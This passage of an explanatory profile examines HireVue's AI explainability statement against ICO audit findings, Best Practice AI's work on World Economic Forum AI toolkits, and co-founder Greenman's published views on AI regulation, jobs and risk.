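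HireVue's record on updating the statement is mixed. It has revised the statement twice in three years and published a list of the changes (HireVue, 2024). It has also replaced both its language model and its scoring model since 2022, so the ICO's review can't cover the system now in use, and the 2025 text doesn't mention the ICO. But the copy of the 2022 statement on HireVue's website has "2025" in its file name, so an applicant could easily mistake it for the current one.

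### Explaining a system and testing it

HireVue is a client of Best Practice AI and the statement's first listed author. Zuloaga says the outsiders asked questions and revised text, but she doesn't mention them running the software or recalculating the figures. Readers therefore have to trust HireVue on the points where it has the most reason to want to look good.

Best Practice AI accepts part of this criticism. In its case study for the government, it writes that a statement can propose improvements but "cannot make them happen". It also expects clients to have paid for audits, such as tests for bias, before they start. But the firm lists "compliance with relevant regulation" among the things a statement demonstrates. That goes too far, since a company can clearly describe an unlawful system.

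HireVue responds that it has commissioned separate audits. In one, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In another, Landers Workforce Science found no weakness that critically undermined the company's approach. HireVue paid for these audits and chose which lines to quote, but they are better evidence about the software than the explainability statement is. The company also argues that its software should be compared with human interviewers, whose biases are harder to detect and correct.

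Some findings from the ICO's later audits support the idea of explainability statements. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that make AI recruitment tools, including tools that score interview transcripts and games, and made 296 recommendations. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) names none of the companies, so readers cannot tell whether HireVue was among them. The ICO praised providers that shared detailed information online about how their AI worked and told the others to explain its logic to employers, both of which HireVue had been doing since 2022.

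Two other findings are awkward for HireVue, and the first concerns legal responsibility. Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data and has most of the duties, while a "processor" only follows the controller's instructions. In both the 2022 and 2025 statements, HireVue describes itself as a processor and tells applicants to take any challenge to the employer.

The ICO found that several providers had wrongly called themselves processors. It said that a provider that uses applicants' data from many employers to develop its own shared tool is the controller for that work. HireVue appears to do this when it trains its models on interviews from different companies. It could answer this objection if it had fully anonymised the interviews first, but it doesn't claim this in the statement. Simmons & Simmons, which co-authored the statement, repeated the ICO's rule in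 *AI in recruitment* (2025).

The second problem is human review. HireVue insists that the employer always makes the final decision. But the 2022 statement includes a chart of what a recruiter should do with each band of scores:

| Band | Score | Recruiter's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 67% to 100% | Advance the candidate |
| Middle | 36% to 66% | Watch the interview, then advance, hold or reject |
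| Low | 0% to 33% | Watch the interview "if volumes are insufficient", then hold or reject |

An employer with plenty of applicants could follow this chart and reject everyone in the low band without reviewing their applications. (Scores of 34% and 35% don't appear in any band, presumably by mistake.) Simmons & Simmons, in its summary of the ICO's audit, describes almost the same situation as an example of automated decision-making, in which the tool scores applicants and the recruiter doesn't review those at the bottom. If the ICO saw this chart in 2022, its review didn't settle whether the practice was lawful. The instructions aren't in the text of the 2025 version, which instead gives applicants the right to have a person rate their answers.

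Employers' practice seems to have been worse than vendors described. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that in practice the tools were making decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to DLA Piper (2026). The employers took part voluntarily, and the findings can't be attributed to HireVue's customers in particular. They do show why a vendor's assurance that "the employer decides" can't be relied on until someone checks what the employer does.

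Since 5 February 2026, UK law has allowed employers to use automated decisions more freely, provided they have safeguards and let people challenge the outcome, as Kingsley Napley explains. Applicants can't challenge a decision effectively without knowing how the system reached it, so a clear explanation is arguably more useful to them now than it was in 2022.

### Greenman's part and Gordon's

Greenman spoke for the firm at both launches. In 2021 he said the statements would be "a critical part of rolling out AI systems" that keep the public's trust, and in 2022 he said a growing number of organisations were preparing them. Healthily and HireVue are the only two such organisations the firm names on its team page.

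Gordon may well have done more of the work on the explainability statements than Greenman. He was the firm's press contact for the Healthily launch, and the firm lists AI explainability as one of his specialities but not among Greenman's speaking topics. This is an inference, because neither Healthily nor HireVue has identified the consultants who drafted the statements.

Gordon also defended AI hiring in the press. In December 2021 he replied to a Financial Times column that blamed AI for making job applications more miserable. He argued that people hold AI to a standard they would never apply to human interviewers, who can be "rude, lazy and unsympathetic". The firm was probably already working on HireVue's statement by then, because the statement took a year and came out the following March.

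The firm also lists giving evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI among its achievements, but does not say who gave it. Of the two founders, Gordon is more likely to have given it, because only his profile mentions working with the group. In 2021 the firm said it had a place on the group's task force on business adoption of AI.

Best Practice AI calls the all-party group "UK Parliament's AI scrutiny committee", which is wrong. All-party groups are informal bodies that MPs and members of the House of Lords set up around a shared interest. They have no official status in Parliament and can't compel witnesses to attend, and the government doesn't have to reply to their reports. Select committees carry out the formal scrutiny of government departments.

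## World Economic Forum work and public views on AI, 2019 to 2026

Greenman's own policy work was mostly at the World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation that gathers business and political leaders in Davos each January. He sat on its Global AI Council, which, like the all-party group in Parliament, had no power to make rules.

### The Global AI Council

The Forum announced the council at Davos on 23 January 2019, according to Pandaily's *World Economic Forum Establishes "A.I. Council"*. The co-chairs were Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google China, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The council first met in San Francisco that May, alongside five other Forum councils on subjects such as drones and blockchain. The six councils had more than 200 members in total. VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches Global AI Council to address governance gaps* names IBM,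 the engineers' association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology) and ministers from the UK, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates among the AI council's first members.

The Forum gave all six councils the same four tasks, which The Blockchain reproduces: to share experience of regulation between countries, find and help close gaps in public policy or company governance, work towards a common view of good policy, and advise the Forum's technology centre on its projects. Governments and companies were free to ignore the results, so any influence had to come through the members, some of whom held power elsewhere. According to Best Practice AI, Jeremy Wright, then the UK minister for digital affairs, chaired a meeting on 11 June 2019 about the council's priorities.

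On 8 May, three weeks before the first meeting, Best Practice AI (2019) announced that Greenman had accepted an invitation to join. He was still a member in January 2022. By 2025, Brunswick Review described him as a former member who had served for four years, so he probably left around 2023. He had kept a place in the Forum's Expert Network, a pool of specialists.

The only council meeting he has described in any detail took place at Davos on 22 January 2020. In *Reflections on AI from Davos 2020*, an essay he published that February and reposted in 2022, he names the musician will.i.am as a member and recalls discussing with the economist Joseph Stiglitz how anyone could explain a neural network with a billion parameters. He doesn't mention any council decisions.

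### The "first UK AI firm"

Best Practice AI's *Built on experience. Not theory* says the firm was the first UK AI company to join both the Global AI Council and the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The claim goes back to the May 2019 press release. The text of that release is narrower than its headline, saying that Greenman joined the council and that the firm was the first UK AI company to join the Centre's AI programme.

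The Centre opened in San Francisco in March 2017. It brings governments, companies and academics together to write and test guidance on new technologies, and says it helped Rwanda write its drone rules. The World Economic Forum (2019) announced that more than 100 organisations had joined the Centre's network by January 2019. Membership let a company work on the Centre's projects but didn't certify the company's quality.

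The Forum hasn't confirmed that Best Practice AI came first. Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI, praised the firm in the press release but didn't repeat the claim, and the Forum's short profile of the firm, *BestPractice.AI*, doesn't mention it. The claim may well be true, since both bodies were new, but it rests on the firm's word and requires counting a management consultancy as an AI company.

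A speakers' agency adds another title in Speakout's *Former Global Innovator, Co-Founder of Mapquest & Global AI Council Member*. The agency doesn't explain "Global Innovator". The Forum has used the name for a community of start-ups and growing companies, so it probably described the firm's membership and not a personal award. (The agency's page ends by inviting readers to book "Joe", so it's not the most careful of sources.)

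### The board toolkit

The firm was invited to the Centre after working on a WEF toolkit for company boards, part of a project called Empowering AI Leadership. The Forum released the toolkit on 17 January 2020, after a year's work with more than 100 companies and technology experts, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020).

The toolkit is for directors who have to oversee AI without building it. Its overview, the World Economic Forum's *Empowering AI Leadership*, lists 13 modules that roughly match the work of board committees, such as audit, risk, ethics and cybersecurity. The press release gives the number as 12. The module on sustainable development looks like a late addition, because the overview introduces seven strategy modules but lists eight. Each module explains a subject, sets out the board's duties, provides questions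 or worksheets and suggests an agenda for a first discussion. The Forum advises every director to read at least the ethics module.

The main worksheet in the World Economic Forum's *Governance* module helps a board decide who is responsible for what. Suppose a lender uses software to approve or refuse loans. Its directors would go through four steps:

1. **Choose the activities to govern.** The worksheet lists several dozen. The lender crosses out any that don't apply, such as sharing data with outsiders, and adds any that are missing. It keeps "providing recourse", which includes letting customers ask for a review of an AI decision.
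2. **Check who governs each one now.** The lender has a team for complaints about fees, but nobody reviews automated refusals. The directors mark this activity "not currently governed".
3. **Settle the structure.** The directors ask whether an existing committee has the time, skills and independence to take on AI, and whether the company needs an ethics board. Here they choose the risk committee and set up a small ethics board.
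4. **Assign the work.** Each person or group gets a letter for the kind of responsibility it has.

The finished row for customers' appeals might look like this, with letters from the toolkit and made-up assignments.

| Who | Letter | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Head of lending | R | Recommends a way to review refusals |
| Ethics board | C | Gives advice that nobody has to follow |
| Chief operating officer | D | Decides on the procedure |
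| Risk committee | A | Approves the decision |
| Complaints team | E | Carries out the reviews |
| Full board | O | Looks over what the committee approved |

The exercise is useful because it shows that customers whom the software wrongly refused had nobody to appeal to. But it settles only who decides, and leaves the quality of the decision to the company. Companies using the worksheet have to define "performance levels considered unacceptable", for instance, but it includes no suggested levels. The lender could fill in every box and still tolerate many wrongful refusals.

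An early review in Forbes, *The World Economic Forum Jumps On the Artificial Intelligence Bandwagon* (2020), made a similar point more kindly. It called the toolkit "high level" and attributed this to boards having "broad but shallow oversight" of companies. The reviewer had looked only at the overview and the ethics section.

The overview lists Best Practice AI as one of the toolkit's co-creators, along with companies including IBM, Accenture and the Spanish bank BBVA. Ana Rollán of BBVA led the project. The Forum's press release listed the firm only among "the many others who contributed", but Firth-Butterfield called it "a key part of the team". The overview doesn't name Greenman, and neither he nor the Forum has said which modules he worked on.

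The overview is also relevant to the argument about whether MapQuest was AI, because its first example of what AI now lets companies do "that they could never do before" is finding "the fastest route to a destination". Greenman's co-creators therefore shared his broad definition of AI, but route-finding was not new, since MapQuest had been giving driving directions since the 1990s.

### The C-suite toolkit and the firm's count of five

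The second WEF toolkit, published on 12 January 2022, is for the C-suite (the chief executive and other top managers). *Empowering AI Leadership* (2022) presents it as a single place for executives to learn about the issues and find the right questions. The questions cover strategy, staff and organisation, company readiness, running AI projects, and managing the risks. The toolkit also has sections on sustainability and on AI in industry.

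Sarkar and Evgeniou (2022) explain in *Artificial intelligence* that AI can let a company swap staff costs, which rise with each extra customer, for the fixed cost of software. Suppose an insurer pays its staff £4 to process each claim, and software would cost £200,000 a year regardless of volume. The software is cheaper above 50,000 claims a year. If checking the system's decisions adds £1 a claim, the break-even point rises to about 66,700, so a smaller insurer might do better to keep its staff. Sarkar and Evgeniou warn executives to expect such extra costs from poor data and from managing a model's risks after launch.

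INSEAD, the business school that supported the research, published *AI*, an article about the toolkit, in INSEAD Knowledge. The article is blunter, telling executives to tie each project to a business goal, start with a simple model they can explain, and avoid complicated ones that add only a little accuracy. It warns that executives badly underestimate the work of cleaning data. It also asks who is responsible when a driverless car crashes or an applicant sues over an algorithm's hiring advice, but doesn't answer, which is typical of the toolkit's approach. Sarkar and Evgeniou defend this approach by arguing that on such a broad subject the right questions can matter more than the answers.

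Greenman was again a contributor. In the World Economic Forum's *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022), he says Best Practice AI was "delighted to contribute" its experience, and compares AI to the internet, saying "it feels optional until it's too late." Deloitte and PwC, which sell advice on AI as Best Practice AI does, also praised the toolkit in the release.

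Best Practice AI counts five WEF toolkits but names only three on its team page, the two above and *AI Governance Journey*. A fourth may be the guide that Singapore's government produced with the Forum to help organisations assess their own AI governance. Greenman wrote in 2020 that the firm had been "invited to provide input" to it. The firm doesn't identify the fifth. It sometimes says that it "co-authored" the toolkits and sometimes that it "contributed" to them, and the second is the safer description.

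The firm says boards worldwide now use this work, but there is no independent evidence for that. When the Forum launched the C-suite toolkit, it urged organisations to try it and share what they learned, but it gave no figures then and has named no company that did so. AICD's *Does your board have an ethical AI toolkit?* (2020) recommended the board toolkit to Australian directors, but the AICD, their professional institute, had helped to create it. Altmetric tracks mentions of publications, and its *Empowering AI Leadership* shows a policy citation of the C-suite toolkit, but that citation comes from the Forum itself. Some boards may have used the toolkits privately, since companies seldom publish how their directors prepare for meetings.

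### From the pandemic to the generative AI boom

In the Davos essay, Greenman agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI needs regulation. His example was facial recognition, which can catch criminals and shorten airport queues but can also help a government persecute an ethnic group. He thought governments should deal with such risks together, and he left Davos optimistic that powerful people were settling on "the right agenda".

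Greenman's article for the Forum on COVID-19 probably appeared in April 2020, because it describes Google and Apple's contact-tracing agreement of that month as recent, although his firm dates it to 20 May. He argued that governments could justify using personal data to slow the virus, but would lose public cooperation if they used it carelessly. Singapore's voluntary tracing app depended on that cooperation. About one million people had downloaded it, but he reported that it needed at least 75% of the population of 5.5 million, or about 4.1 million people.

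As safeguards, he proposed that governments delete the data after the crisis, use it only for specific purposes such as contact tracing, and treat all groups equally. They should also tell people what they collect, explain how algorithms reach decisions (which the firm later tried to do in its explainability statements), put named officials in charge, and accept oversight by parliament and independent bodies.

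These rules are sensible, and specific enough for a journalist or an MP to check whether a government is following them. His examples support the argument less well. South Korea, the country he praises most, combined data from card payments, phone locations and CCTV, none of which depends on people choosing to install an app. Its success therefore doesn't show that trust produces cooperation. He might have answered that such a system needs his safeguards even more, but he doesn't discuss how it differs from a voluntary app.

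Greenman's later writing followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Best Practice AI's *Thinking that moves AI forward* lists a February 2023 Washington Post article about "hallucination", language models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently. The firm calls it "our op-ed" without saying which founder wrote it. The data-science site KDnuggets published an essay under Greenman's own name, *Who Will Make Money from the Generative AI Gold Rush?* In it, he considers whether the big technology companies will win by selling the "picks and shovels", and how start-ups that build on their technology can keep competitors out. The subject fits his experience at MapQuest, which licensed most of its map data and then lost to Google.

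### The 2025 Brunswick interview

Greenman gives the fullest statement of his views in a 2025 interview with Brunswick Review, where he calls himself "a techno-optimist". He is optimistic mainly because he thinks generative AI "reduces the cost of expertise", so that many more people can get advice that once required a lawyer or an analyst. He also says that workers fear AI before they try it and enjoy their jobs more afterwards, though he cites no study.

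Greenman is less cheerful about employment. He asks whether there will be massive job losses, answers "probably", and adds that this happens with any major change in technology. He seems more troubled about new graduates. If computers do the junior coding and legal work, he asks, how will beginners gain the experience that senior jobs require? Even if new kinds of work replace the lost jobs overall, a law firm that stops hiring juniors will later run short of experienced lawyers. Greenman has no solution and says society hasn't "clearly thought it through yet". He advises students to get used to AI tools, question what they produce and learn to give precise instructions.

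The other risks he lists include bias, the loss of critical thinking and empathy, killer drones, energy use, inaccurate answers, and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He also mentions that people describe the competition between the US and China as a second nuclear arms race. He doesn't rank these risks or say how likely they are.

Greenman tells companies to treat trustworthy AI as an "offensive move" that will win customers over the long term, not just protection against trouble. That is plausible in banking or healthcare, where customers have a lot to lose. Elsewhere, customers may not be able to tell a well-governed system from a badly governed one, and he gives no example of a company that gained business this way.

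Partly for that reason, the case for regulation doesn't depend on companies seeing an advantage in it, and Greenman supports some regulation. He calls the EU AI Act "quite a sensible approach" because AI for high-risk purposes such as employment, justice and immigration "must be audited". For most of these uses, the Act lets the supplier assess its own system, so "audited" suggests more outside scrutiny than the law requires. Since he spoke, the EU has postponed the requirements for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

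Greenman was impressed by how much knowledge language models could bring together, but he called them "dumb" and thought they lacked common sense and conceptual understanding. He cited a report by Apple as evidence that they only mimic reasoning, and repeated the linguist Emily Bender's description of them as "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that recombine text without understanding it. That was a common view in 2025. But in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

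### Later statements, and loss of control

Greenman doesn't appear to have publicly revised that judgement. The firm's website in 2026 presents the optimistic side of his message, saying that AI is "not about replacing humans" and that people should exercise judgement at every stage of a project. An undated interview with Resiliency The Podcast covers many of the same topics as the Brunswick one, including overdependence, deepfakes and energy use. It also has a segment on a "hidden job boom in AI", a more hopeful subject than the shortage of entry-level work.

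Greenman doesn't take a position in any of these statements on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. He comes closest in the 2020 Davos essay, where he lists "the existential fear of AI" among the fears that dominated public discussion, without saying whether he shared it. In 2025 he said that, for the first time, he didn't think people were "over-worrying" about AI, but he was talking about its effects on business, education and work. The killer drones on his list are weapons that people choose to use, not AI that has escaped human control. He may have a view on loss of control that he hasn't published, so his silence isn't evidence that he dismisses the risk.
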